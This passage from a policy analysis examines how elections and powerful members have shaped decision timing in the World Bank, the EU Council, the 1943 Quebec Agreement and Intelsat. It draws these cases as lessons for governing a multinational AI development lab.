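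The two accounts differ on who benefits. Kersting and Kilby found that the World Bank pays governments faster when they vote with the United States, whereas Dreher and colleagues argue that the United States rewards its friends openly with its own aid and uses the Bank and the IMF for countries it is less close to. Both accounts agree that opposition at home makes the less visible route, through international institutions, more attractive. A government that could not get money or permission from its own legislature might similarly try to get what it wanted through a joint lab, even in a year with no election.

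### Rewards for Security Council members

Ten of the Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) found in *Development aid and international politics* that the World Bank approved more projects for countries while they held these seats, and that the increase faded when they left. A country's need for loans is unlikely to rise and fall with its term on the Council, so the timing suggests a political reason.

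Membership alone may not bring a country extra money. Dreher and colleagues recorded every vote on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015 and found that temporary members received extra money only if they supported the American position.

A Council seat also seems to affect how the Bank grades its work. Its Independent Evaluation Group re-examines about a quarter of completed projects and rates them from 1 to 6. In another of the four studies that Kersting and Kilby reanalysed, Kilby and Michaelowa compared projects that the Bank's own staff had initially rated the same. The evaluators' rating was 0.22 points higher if the borrower was on the Council when they evaluated the project. A seat held when the board approved the project, or when the staff rated it, made no difference.

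The 0.22-point increase is small, but it concerns the unit responsible for independent judgement, a role safety testers would have in a joint lab.

### Elections in the powerful country

The studies of payment speed cover elections in the borrowing country, where a powerful shareholder appears to help a friend stay in office. A minister who wants an AI launch before their own election is in a different position, because the election is in the country exerting the influence. Much less research exists on elections of this kind. Boucher, Chauvet and Ferry (2024), in *Foreign Aid and Power Play*, studied one part of the question, the contracts that companies win to carry out World Bank projects.

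The borrowing government usually chooses the contractor, and the Bank can reject the choice if it finds irregularities. Suppose a French firm bids for a road project in a country that receives French aid. Before a French election, the French government might press the borrower to pick that firm, hoping for campaign donations or good news about jobs. Boucher and colleagues looked for signs of such pressure in 179,187 contracts awarded between 1995 and 2019 to firms from 197 countries. They compared contracts awarded in the months around an election with contracts between the same two countries awarded at other times in the same year.

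Foreign firms won contracts that were on average about 43% larger in the six months before an election in their home country. The effect was mostly limited to countries that allow companies to donate to candidates, and to elections where the incumbent was running. It was also stronger where the firm's country was an important aid donor to the borrower. All the contracts in the data had passed a review by the Bank, which suggests that checking contracts one at a time does not remove the pattern.

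Boucher and colleagues found a cycle in the average size of the contracts that a country's firms won, but little evidence of one in the total value. They suggest that a government finds it easier to push for one large contract than for many small ones. But if the total did not rise, it is unclear how much the country's industry gained.

Companies that are nervous about an election at home may also look for more work abroad, which would produce larger foreign contracts without government pressure. Both explanations fit the finding that the effect is stronger before close elections. The role of the incumbent fits political pressure better, because an election without an incumbent should make companies at least as nervous. Boucher and colleagues advise caution about the motives.

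Even on a cautious reading, this is the closest parallel in the World Bank research to a government using a shared institution before its own election. The benefit went to particular companies and depended on a relationship with another government, which made the formal choice. In a joint lab, a powerful member might similarly press a partner to choose one of the member's companies as the licensed provider, or to sign the contract before polling day, without trying to change the general release date.

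### Elections as a bargaining tool

Borrowing governments can sometimes benefit from an election without having a powerful ally. Rickard and Caraway (2014), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of National Elections*, studied the labour-market conditions that the IMF attaches to its loans, which can include unpopular cuts to public jobs or pay. Governments that negotiated shortly before a democratic election got less demanding conditions. Such a government can plausibly argue that harsh terms would make it lose the election, and the IMF has reason to listen because the next government might abandon the agreement.

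Selection could explain some of this pattern, since a government that expects harsh loan terms may delay those agreements until after the vote and sign only the milder ones before it. If bargaining explains the rest, a small member of a joint lab could use a coming election to persuade its partners to soften a release that would eliminate jobs in its own country.

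## European Union decisions that wait for national elections

An approaching election seems to speed up World Bank payments to favoured governments, but in the European Union (EU) elections more often slow decisions down. In 2013 the EU was negotiating new emission limits for cars, a sensitive subject in Germany, which has a large car industry. Ireland, which was chairing the talks, postponed them shortly before the German federal election, and the EU adopted the limits soon after Chancellor Angela Merkel's re-election. *Negotiating under political uncertainty* (Kleine and Minaudier, 2019) uses this case to introduce a much larger study of whether European laws wait for national elections.

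### Why a minister may prefer no decision

The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from all the member governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes laws, and the Council adopts them unanimously or by majority, depending on the subject. Most laws now also need the elected European Parliament's agreement. National officials settle as much as they can before the ministers meet, and the governments largely control the pace. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh's *In the shadow of the European Council* (2026) gives an average of 639 days for laws that need both the Council and the Parliament.

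Agreeing to a law can lose a minister votes even if few people care about the law itself. Kleine and Minaudier give the example of a government that campaigns on protecting domestic producers. If it then accepts a European deal to liberalise the wine trade, voters may doubt the rest of its promises. The minister can't expect to keep the deal secret, because so many people take part in EU negotiations. Postponing the deal avoids this problem, and staying vague does the government little harm. In a survey experiment that Kleine and Minaudier cite, vague candidates did not put voters off and sometimes attracted them.

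Many laws need only a qualified majority, a threshold well above half the votes, so a single minister often cannot block them. But the government chairing the talks can delay them, and the other governments may be willing to wait.

### How much elections slow the EU down

Kleine and Minaudier studied 14,396 proposals introduced between 1976 and 2006, looking for a slowdown in the 60 days before each of 139 national elections. They counted an election as close if the largest party finished less than five percentage points ahead of the second, as happened in 58 of them. They classed Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Spain as large members.

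A simple comparison of how long proposals took would be misleading, because a proposal that drags on for years is more likely to run into an election. Kleine and Minaudier therefore used a Cox model, which compares proposals of the same age. It estimates the adoption rate, meaning the chance that a proposal still pending on a given day is adopted that day. Leaving out the other factors they controlled for, such as the voting rule and the August holidays, the rate before an election is

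h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β + γ ln t)

where t is the proposal's age in days and h₀ is the usual rate at that age. β is the effect of the election on a new proposal, and γ shows how the effect changes as the proposal gets older. For close elections in large members, β is −0.895 and γ is about 0.1, so the effect is strong at first and then weakens. The table converts their estimates into percentage changes in the adoption rate.

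| Election in the next 60 days | New proposal | After 100 days | After 300 days | After 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, large member | −59% | −36% | −28% | −25% |
| Close, small member | −33% | −7% | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Not close, large member | −28% | −15% | −11% | −10% |
| Not close, small member | −25% | −19% | −18% | −17% |

The 36% figure is a better guide to a typical case than the 59% Kleine and Minaudier emphasise, because the median proposal took 118 days. The 59% applies to a proposal on its first day, when the Council adopts very little. If the Council otherwise works at a steady rate, a 36% slowdown lasting 60 days delays a pending proposal by about three weeks.

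The paper's estimate of the total delay is much larger, at more than 6,000 years across the affected proposals. That is nearly 18 months per proposal, which is hard to believe when even a complete standstill would add only 60 days per election. The calculation appears to assume that the slower pace lasts for a proposal's whole life.

The effect grows with a member's voting weight. For a proposal that is 100 days old, a close election in a country with 10% of the Council's votes lowers the adoption rate by about 21%, compared with 7% for a country with 3% of the votes. Results for individual countries are erratic, partly because each held few elections. The rate fell by 68% before close German elections but rose by 84% before close Polish ones.

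In large member states, a close election slows decisions about twice as much as a safe one, as expected. In small member states, the pattern reverses once a proposal has been pending for a while. The reversal fits poorly with Kleine and Minaudier's explanation, which depends on incumbents becoming more evasive as the result becomes less certain.

The main finding changed little when the study used windows of 30 or 90 days, or when it excluded the 68 early elections, whose dates governments might have chosen for political reasons. The study also reports that a close election in a large member state can matter more than whether the Council needs unanimity or a majority. A joint lab that adopts majority voting to avoid deadlock could therefore still see its decisions stall before elections.

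Governments can speed up EU decisions too. Bressanelli and colleagues studied 2,139 laws and proposals from 1999 to 2024 and found that the EU moved faster, mainly in the early stages of negotiation, on those that national leaders had jointly named as priorities. An election differs from these shared priorities because it gives one government its own reason to want a different date.

### How governments help each other

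The political scientist Christina Schneider argues in *The Responsive Union* (2018) that governments use European negotiations to show voters that they are listening. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, she explains that they take popular positions and defend them in the Council. If they are likely to lose, they try to delay the result until after the election.

Her evidence for postponement comes from proposals negotiated between 1977 and 2009. In the chapter *The Waiting Game* (2018), she finds that the EU was less likely to adopt a proposal close to a national election. Delays were especially likely when governments disagreed strongly and expected an outcome their voters would dislike.

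Governments also seek results they can present as national wins. In *Globalizing Electoral Politics* (2013), Schneider examined the EU's annual budget negotiations from 1977 to 2006 and found that, under some conditions, members gained more from the budget before their elections. A later study of 27 governments, which UC San Diego summarises, found that when an election was near, they were more likely to defend positions that favoured people at home.

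Schneider also ran an experiment in Germany to see whether voters reward this behaviour. Respondents gave their opinions on immigration and bailouts, then chose between invented politicians with randomly varied records. They preferred politicians who had defended the respondent's own view in EU negotiations. Respondents cared very little about a politician's skill at achieving a goal they disagreed with. By the same logic, a minister could gain votes by publicly opposing an unpopular AI release, even if the other members went ahead with it.

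Other governments have a reason to help one that is facing an election, because they will face elections too. In *Signals of Responsiveness* (2018), Schneider says that a government can get what it needs through its own bargaining power or reciprocal agreements with other governments. The Council's habit of seeking consensus makes such favours easier to arrange quietly, and small countries can benefit too.

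The evidence for these favours is mostly indirect. A government might gain more from the budget before an election because its partners were generous or because it bargained harder. Kleine and Minaudier doubt that favours explain the delays they found, since favours should help every member, regardless of its size or how close the race is. This objection is persuasive for large members, but the EU also slows down before safe elections in small countries, which looks more like routine courtesy than a tactic by a government worried about losing.

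### Germany and the Greek bailout

Schneider and Slantchev's *The Domestic Politics of International Cooperation* examines one suspected delay in detail. In early 2010 Greece was struggling to pay its debts, and the other euro countries had to decide whether to rescue it. They had settled their main disagreements by mid-April, but Germany held out until early May. By then the crisis had spread, and the rescue cost more than twice the original estimate. Many Germans opposed the bailout, and important regional elections were approaching.

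Schneider and Slantchev considered several other reasons for the delay. Germany was probably not trying to make others pay its share, because contributions depended on the size of each economy. The German parliament wasn't the obstacle either, since the opposition was urging the government to introduce the necessary law. Some governments had pressured others for better terms, but they had stopped well before the crisis escalated.

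The delay also failed politically. Merkel had to agree to the bailout before the elections, and her party did badly in them.

To explain why a government might try this, Schneider and Slantchev built a model in which voters know what their government tends to favour but can judge how serious a crisis is only by whether it acts. Germany benefited so much from the euro that voters expected Merkel to support a bailout whether or not Greece needed one, so they learned little from her support. A government less attached to the euro could have convinced them by the end of April that the bailout was necessary. In the model, if voters in both countries firmly believe that no action is necessary, their governments may refuse to act even in a real emergency, unless waiting does too much harm.

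### Hiding a decision or waiting for the next government

In these accounts the incumbent delays to hide a decision from voters, but partners can also cause a delay if they don't want to make a deal with a government that may soon be out of office. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) points out that an election determines who will control foreign policy, which affects what leaders are willing to agree to beforehand. But in the model described in Political Science Now's *Re-election and Renegotiation*, a possible change of government can make an agreement more or less likely. A partner that prefers the incumbent may hurry to sign before the vote.

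An incumbent that delays a decision to hide it from voters has captured the timing, because the decision would go ahead on the same evidence if the election were a year later.

Partners who wait may be trying to learn something the whole project needs to know. Suppose a joint lab plans to send a model's weights to a member country where the opposition has promised to abandon the lab's security rules. The election will show whether the weights would be safe there, so waiting is a response to evidence about risk. But if a partner delayed the decision in the hope that the next government would give it a larger share of the profits, that would also be capture.

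*National elections in a globalizing world* (Kleine, 2018) adds a simpler cause of delay, that campaigns take up politicians' time. This matters less in the EU, where officials do most of the negotiating. A joint lab whose ministers approved each release themselves would be more prone to such delays.

Kleine and Minaudier think little of the delay in the EU comes from partners waiting for a new government. EU laws take effect without national ratification, so a new government can't easily undo them. But partners might still wait because a new government could vote differently on a pending law. Close elections in large member states have a stronger effect, but this could be because they give the incumbent more reason to hide a decision or because they leave partners less sure who will be in power.

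Which decisions governments delay is better evidence of why they delay. If incumbents are hiding unpopular decisions from voters, they should delay those and let popular ones go ahead. If partners are unsure about the next government, any decision on which the incumbent and the opposition disagree should be delayed, whether or not it is popular. Schneider finds that governments delay when they expect an outcome voters will dislike, which points towards hiding.

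Germany alone wanted to delay the Greek bailout, despite growing pressure to act immediately. Regional elections could weaken Merkel but would not replace the national government, so her partners had no new government to wait for.

When a delay ends is also evidence of its cause. An incumbent has little left to hide from voters once the polls close, but partners may have to wait months for a new coalition to form. Confidential decisions could be another test, since secrecy would give an incumbent less reason to postpone but leave its partners just as uncertain about who would govern next.

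### A release that voters fear

Approving an AI system that voters fear would be unpopular, as approving the Greek bailout was, so a minister facing an election would have a reason to wait. The EU evidence suggests that governments would tend to delay such a release until after the vote, especially if a large member had a close race. The other members might agree to wait because they would want the same favour later.

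The delay would probably affect the public launch more than the lab's own use of the system, so by election day the lab's most advanced system might be well ahead of anything the public had heard about.

A government known for enthusiasm about AI would also struggle to reassure voters, even if the safety tests were good, because voters would expect it to support the release anyway. Approval from a more sceptical member could be more convincing. Schneider and Slantchev find that differences between governments can make their signals more credible, so a joint lab might gain public trust by including governments that are hard to persuade.

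A delay of a few weeks would often do little harm, and it could give testers useful time. It would do more harm if the system were urgently needed, for example to find security flaws before criminals did. If a joint lab held several releases until after a vote, its members might also be tempted to approve them quickly, with less time to examine each one. Kleine and Minaudier found that the EU decides new proposals faster when it has a larger backlog.

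## The Quebec Agreement and consent to use the atomic bomb

Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the United States could not use the atomic bomb against another country without British consent. This gave Britain a stronger right than a minister in the EU, who can often only delay a decision that most of the other governments want. The agreement is probably the closest historical parallel to a joint lab whose members must each approve a deployment. Britain consented about a month before the bombing of Hiroshima, but it had almost no influence over the date.

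### What the two governments agreed

Britain began its bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, in 1941, and the American Manhattan Project soon overtook it. Prime Minister Winston Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt merged the two at Quebec. Their agreement, available as Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, has five clauses. In the first three, the governments promised never to use the weapon against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and not to give third parties information about it unless both agreed.

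The fourth clause let the US president set the terms on which Britain shared in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages, because the United States was bearing most of the cost. Churchill gave up any interest in these advantages beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world".

The fifth clause created a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled questions about what the agreement meant. Canada had a seat because it contributed to the project, but did not sign the agreement and had no right of consent.

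Committee members and their closest technical advisers were to share everything. Information about building and running large plants was to be shared only under arrangements that the Committee approved. In practice, the Americans told the British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal nothing about the chemistry of plutonium or the reactors that produced it for the bomb.

The promise about consent is a single sentence. It doesn't specify how much notice or what information a partner should get, or whether the partner consents to using the weapon in general or against a particular target on a particular date. A dispute over any of these points would have gone to a committee on which Americans held half the seats.

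### Why Britain accepted the commercial clause

Britain could have had better terms earlier. In October 1941, when British research was ahead, Roosevelt suggested that the two countries run their projects jointly, but Churchill did not reply until December. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, was warning Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset". The Americans decided that autumn to go ahead independently and then stopped sharing information. In February 1943 Churchill asked Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins for cooperation to resume, in a message included in the US Office of the Historian's *List of papers*.

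The alternative was for Britain to build its own bomb, which looked unaffordable. A uranium plant alone might have cost £53 million. The whole programme would have needed about 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and it would probably have finished too late to affect the war in Europe.

American officials also suspected that Britain wanted their research for a post-war nuclear industry, partly because the director of Tube Alloys came from the chemical company ICI. In May 1943 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, told them that Britain was interested in the weapon rather than the industry. The commercial clause put that assurance in writing. Britain could accept the clause fairly easily, since nobody knew whether atomic energy would make money and Britain could not get the information anywhere else.

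Churchill may have had a larger aim. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, argues that Churchill valued the joint project as a step towards permanent union between Britain and the United States, perhaps with a common citizenship. In May 1944 he admitted to Cherwell that people might later think he had been too trusting, but added, "I have no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us."

Britain signed away its commercial claims at once, in return for information that the United States would share over several years and could stop sharing at any time. A small member of a joint lab that gave up future profits for early access to models would take the same risk. It would also come to depend on the access, and might then hesitate to vote against the partner that provided it. Hymans reports that two British official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, saw this hesitation in Britain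 in 1945. Britain hoped that the Americans would continue the cooperation after the war if it made no difficulties over the use of the bomb.

### How Britain gave its consent

Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson represented Britain on the Committee. The dates below come from the correspondence that Hymans describes.

| Date in 1945 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Wilson tells London that the Americans will soon need to know Britain's views on using the bomb |
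| 2 May | Anderson asks Churchill for his comments |
| 21 May | Churchill sends a short reply, and Anderson drafts instructions for Wilson the same day |
| 18 June | Churchill returns the draft with minor changes |
| 28 June | Wilson asks for final confirmation |
| 1 July | Churchill initials the approval |
| 4 July | Wilson informs the Committee |

The process took 65 days, and for 47 of them the papers were waiting for Churchill. In *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*, Ruane dates the approval to 2 July and puts more of the blame for the delay on the Americans. In his account, British officials became uneasy at Washington's silence and urged Churchill to raise the matter with Harry Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died in April. Churchill preferred to trust the Americans. His officials then enquired privately in Washington and learned that the Quebec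 Agreement did not bind the new president. By June the Americans had chosen the first target on their own.

The official record of Britain's consent is very short. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* lists the members present as the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, who chaired the meeting; the American science administrator Vannevar Bush; Wilson; and the Canadian minister C. D. Howe. Wilson said that his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and that Churchill might wish to discuss it with Truman when they met in Germany. The Committee "took note" that the two governments had agreed, without debating the decision or voting on it.

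Very few people in Britain had any part in this. Churchill had refused to brief the Cabinet, the ministers for the armed services or the military Chiefs of Staff. When Anderson asked him to tell more of them, he wrote in the margin of the request, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister before the bomb fell, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about it. Britain held a general election on 5 July, the day after the Committee met, but the project was secret, so Churchill could not have expected his consent to win or lose any votes.

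Churchill also gave his consent without some of the most important evidence. Nobody had yet tested a bomb, and Hymans believes that Churchill still thought of it as a bigger explosive rather than a new kind of weapon. His view changed on 22 July, nearly three weeks after he consented, when he read the full report of the first test. His consent covered any number of attacks on Japan, so the Americans did not need to ask again before bombing Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

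### Whether Britain could have refused

Britain had a legal right to refuse but little practical chance of stopping the attack. *What's the Context?* (2015), a post on the British government's History of Government blog, quotes the judgement that the balance of power "lay too heavily with the United States" for Britain to oppose the decision. Hymans also finds it hard to imagine a British veto succeeding against strong American determination. The Americans had the bombs, the aircraft and the island bases, and Ruane considers their request for consent a diplomatic courtesy.

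A simple calculation shows why a weaker partner might not even try. Suppose that q is the chance that the stronger partner would respect a refusal, D is what the delay would be worth to the weaker one, and C is what it would lose if the stronger partner ended cooperation in response. Refusing makes sense only if

qD > C

If an attempt to secure a delay has a one in ten chance of success, the delay has to be worth more than ten times the lost cooperation. Britain's figures are unknown, but its chance of success was probably low, and cooperation was highly valuable to it because it wanted its own bomb after the war.

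Churchill did not want to refuse consent in any case. Gowing concluded that ministers did not think Britain had to form a view on using the bomb. Hymans replies that Churchill had made sure hardly anyone could raise the question. Churchill's three closest advisers on the bomb all had doubts about using it without more diplomacy first. Anderson was deeply concerned, and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Cherwell wrote in March 1945 that Britain could no longer intervene in the American debate, but he expected the Americans to propose some form of international control before they used the bomb.

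Hymans thinks these men had a better opportunity in 1944, when American policy was still unsettled. In March of that year Anderson proposed a study of international control and an early approach to the Soviet Union. After Churchill turned him down twice, Anderson and his colleagues arranged for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to make the case to Churchill and then to Roosevelt. Churchill scolded Bohr, but Roosevelt seemed sympathetic. But in September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, New York, and rejected any international agreement on the bomb's "control and use". By July 1945 Anderson was keeping Bohr in London until the attack was over.

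It is uncertain how much a united British government could have achieved in 1944, since Roosevelt signed the Hyde Park memorandum too. But Hymans argues persuasively that Britain could more plausibly have influenced the decision then than vetoed it later. By the time Britain had to answer, the United States had already planned on its consent. A member of a joint lab would be in a similar position if its partners did not ask for its consent until they had trained the model and promised it to users.

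The consent clause also gave Britain no way to propose anything. On 18 July, at the Potsdam conference, Churchill urged Truman to soften the demand for Japan's unconditional surrender, a change that might have ended the war without the bomb. Truman refused. Churchill could have tried to make his consent depend on a warning, a date or easier surrender terms, but he had already given it without conditions.

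### The bomb test and the Potsdam conference

The first atomic test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the day before Truman, Churchill and the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin opened their conference at Potsdam. Writers sometimes say that the Americans timed the test to suit the conference, but the historian Gar Alperovitz argues in *Atomic Diplomacy* that Truman postponed the conference until the test because he wanted to know whether he had the bomb before he bargained with Stalin.

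The evidence that Truman delayed the conference for the bomb test is fairly strong. Hymans summarises Alperovitz's finding that the few advisers who knew about the bomb supported the delay, while nearly all the others opposed it because American troops were leaving Europe and the country's bargaining position seemed to be weakening. When Truman heard that the test had worked, he told the diplomat Joseph Davies that it had taken "a great load off my mind". He had told Churchill that he could not leave Washington before the American budget year ended on 30 June, which would explain a delay into July but not his relief at the test result.

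Churchill's behaviour is harder to fit into this account. He knew about the bomb, yet he pressed for an early meeting and was furious when Truman insisted on waiting. Alperovitz suggests that Churchill did not want to stake so much in Europe on a test that might fail. Hymans thinks he had not understood how much the bomb would matter.

The test itself depended on technical work. The plutonium bomb used a new design in which explosives had to squeeze the core evenly from all sides, and scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory did not trust it without a trial. They first aimed for 4 July, but the components could not be ready before mid-July. Diplomacy seems to have mattered in the final days. The test's weather forecaster preferred 18 to 21 July, but waiting until then would have meant missing the start of the Potsdam conference, which the leaders had planned for 16 July. According to a history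 excerpted by Perlego, an online library, the conference opened a day late because Stalin had not arrived. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that he had been under intense pressure to finish before Potsdam.

The conference date therefore probably moved by weeks to suit the bomb, and the test date by no more than a few days to suit the conference. Those few days could still have mattered, because rain or the wrong wind could have ruined the measurements or carried radioactive dust towards towns. The Quebec Agreement gave Britain no say in the timing of the test, since it required consent only for using the weapon against another country. The Americans made the decisions about testing and, in practice, set the date of the conference, although Churchill objected to that date.

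The History of Government blog says that weather and military considerations determined the exact dates of the attacks, but that politics was also important. A Soviet attack on Japanese forces, expected around 8 August, might have had unwelcome consequences after the war. Churchill wrote on 23 July that the United States clearly did not want the Soviet Union to join the war against Japan then, although Ruane notes that only days earlier Truman had welcomed Stalin's promise to join it.

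If the Americans did hurry to end the war before the Soviet Union could claim a share of the victory, they were pursuing a national advantage alongside the agreement's shared aim of winning the war. This isn't a clear case of capture, because Churchill also wanted a quick end to the war and had begun to see the bomb as a way to put pressure on Stalin. But the agreement would have given him little help if he had wanted a different date, since the United States controlled the schedule and Britain had approved the use of the bomb before a date was set.

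### How the consent clause ended

The consent clause lasted less than four and a half years. In November 1945 British and American officials agreed to replace mutual consent with "prior consultation", but the governments never completed the new agreement, so the old clause remained in force. In April 1946 Truman told Attlee that he did not feel obliged to help Britain build an atomic plant. Later that year Congress passed the McMahon Act, which ended information sharing.

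Congress passed that law without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. He and Churchill had agreed in a memorandum at Hyde Park that full cooperation should continue after the defeat of Japan. The American copy was lost because someone had filed it among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently thinking that Tube Alloys had to do with naval guns or boiler tubes. The British sent Stimson a photocopy in July 1945, and the head of the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves, doubted that it was genuine.

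American legislators learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947. Many were outraged that a foreign government could veto the use of American bombs, and they pressed Truman to remove the clause. On 7 January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the agreement with an understanding known as the modus vivendi, which allowed limited sharing of technical information. The change ended both Britain's right of consent and the president's power to set the terms of Britain's commercial share.

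The clause had some bargaining value in 1947 because it angered Americans, but Britain had already started its own bomb programme that January. A public treaty for a joint lab would be harder to mislay or disown than a secret promise between two leaders, but it would still leave the weaker members exposed if one partner physically held the models and could run them without the others.

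## Intelsat and the protection of an existing satellite network

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's AGI plan, was an international organisation that owned and ran a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States founded it with its allies in August 1964. Unlike Britain under the Quebec Agreement, Intelsat's smaller members had a real chance of stopping some American proposals, though a united Europe could delay the most urgent ones for only 60 days. The United States also had power outside the treaty, because its allies had no rocket of their own that could put a communications satellite into the right orbit.

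### How the founders divided the votes

A committee governed Intelsat, and each member had votes in proportion to its share of the costs. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the founders based those shares on estimates of long-distance telephone traffic. The estimates included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

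Forethought puts that share at 60.1%, but the list of members in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives 61.0%. The treaty's figure also fits better with the guaranteed American majority. New members could together hold no more than 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The United States would therefore keep at least 0.83 × 61.0 = 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports. If it had started with 60.1%, its share could have fallen to 49.9%, just short of a majority.

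The committee had to seek unanimous agreement first, and it usually succeeded. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast settled routine matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the main budget, large contracts and launches, needed the support of members who together held at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member. The United States therefore needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 votes. The other members could not pass such a decision without the United States, because they would have needed 73.5 votes and had only 39 between them.

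For some of these decisions, the requirement fell from 12.5 to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. The lower figure applied only to the treaty's first two goals, a trial satellite in 1965 and basic global coverage in late 1967, so later satellites always needed 12.5.

The American votes belonged to Comsat, a private company that the United States had set up by law in 1962. Comsat also managed the network for all the members. It prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and evaluated companies' bids. It had ordered the first satellite, Early Bird, before the treaty existed, so the allies had no vote on that order, and the treaty required the committee to honour such contracts.

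### Which allies could block a decision

Each percentage point was one vote. If R is the number of votes held by allies who refuse, the United States can still count on at most 39 − R votes from the others. A decision passes when

39 − R ≥ 12.5 in the first 60 days, and 39 − R ≥ 8.5 after that.

To block a decision, allies therefore needed more than 26.5 votes at first and more than 30.5 later. The 15 European members together had exactly 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5.

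| Members refusing | Votes left to join the American ones | First 60 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and West Germany | 18.4 | Passes | Passes |
| The same three with Canada, Australia and Japan | 9.9 | Blocked | Passes |
| All of Europe except West Germany | 14.6 | Passes | Passes |
| All of Europe | 8.5 | Blocked | Passes |
| All of Europe with Japan | 6.5 | Blocked | Blocked |

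As Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) points out, the United States needed no European support once the 60 days had passed. The exact match between 8.5 and the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan is unlikely to be an accident, since the Americans had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. But any one of the three could have turned Europe's temporary block into a lasting one.

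New members would have upset this balance, because their arrival reduced the founders' votes while the thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 votes stayed fixed. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could have joined Canada, Australia and Japan to give the United States the 12.5 it needed without any European support, even on the first day. If the newcomers had sided with Europe instead, those three countries would have had slightly less than 8.5 votes, and Europe could have blocked a decision indefinitely.

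The 60-day rule weakened only the allies' power to delay. The United States could refuse its own consent for as long as it liked, so waiting did not help a member that wanted a satellite launched against American wishes.

### How national interests affected the timetable

The American government wanted a quick success in the Cold War. In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The recommendations he accepted included a moon landing and a global satellite network. American officials hoped the network would spread American culture in developing countries and keep them from becoming communist.

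The US government accepted a later start for international satellite service to get a system that suited its foreign policy and its armed forces. The telephone company AT&T planned to use satellites in lower orbits and would probably have started service sooner. The government preferred satellites that stay above the same point on the Earth, because they needed simpler ground stations and could serve poorer countries more easily.

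American haste affected the date of the treaty more clearly than the date of any launch. The United States kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would slow them down. It also accepted temporary terms and left the hardest disagreements for later. Negotiations took two years. Early Bird was launched in April 1965, but Intelsat did not cover the globe until 1969, about two years after the treaty's target.

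American officials expected European governments to resist, because those governments wanted to protect the cable and radio networks linking them to their current and former colonies. Plans for new transatlantic cables gave the Americans another reason to hurry, since cheap cable capacity could have taken Intelsat's customers. The US government pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it preferred satellites to cables wherever both were practical. However, there is little sign that Europe's interest in cables delayed a satellite. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and bargained for better terms instead.

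One of those terms was a promise to negotiate a permanent agreement, which members hoped would take effect by 1 January 1970. Everyone expected Europe to be in a stronger position by then, so the United States wanted the temporary arrangement to last as long as possible. The permanent treaty, published as the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), came into force on 12 February 1973. The three-year delay suited the United States, but that does not prove the United States caused it.

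European governments also wanted contracts for their companies. The temporary treaty required Intelsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among the members only when bids were comparable. American companies were well ahead, so they won nearly all the contracts at first. A European project outside Intelsat could give other companies the experience they lacked.

### The Symphonie satellites

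France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. The CIA memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) concluded that they wanted to catch up in space technology, win more Intelsat contracts and avoid a minor role in satellite communications. The project seems to have helped with the contracts. Companies outside the United States got none of the work on Intelsat's first satellite, 6% on the third generation and 28% to 37% on the fourth.

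In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA to launch both satellites. That October, NASA offered to do so for a fee if the two sides could agree on "the experimental character of the project". It added that any later use for regular service would have to follow Intelsat's rules. The directors took this as a refusal to launch a working commercial system and chose Europa II, a European rocket still in development.

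The Americans had reason to doubt that Symphonie was only an experiment. According to the CIA, a French official said in early 1968 that the satellites would go into regular use after testing. He later said France had dropped the idea, but that another project might follow. By 1969 France was asking how the United States would react if Symphonie carried telephone traffic and television to African countries.

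Symphonie fell years behind schedule, mostly for reasons unrelated to the American conditions. The partners took 16 months to choose a main contractor, and they had to keep reassigning work so that French and German companies received equal shares. The satellites also had to be small enough for Europa II, so they lost one of their three transmitting antennas. By December 1970 the expected date of the first launch had slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973, and the cost had risen from $40 million to almost $130 million.

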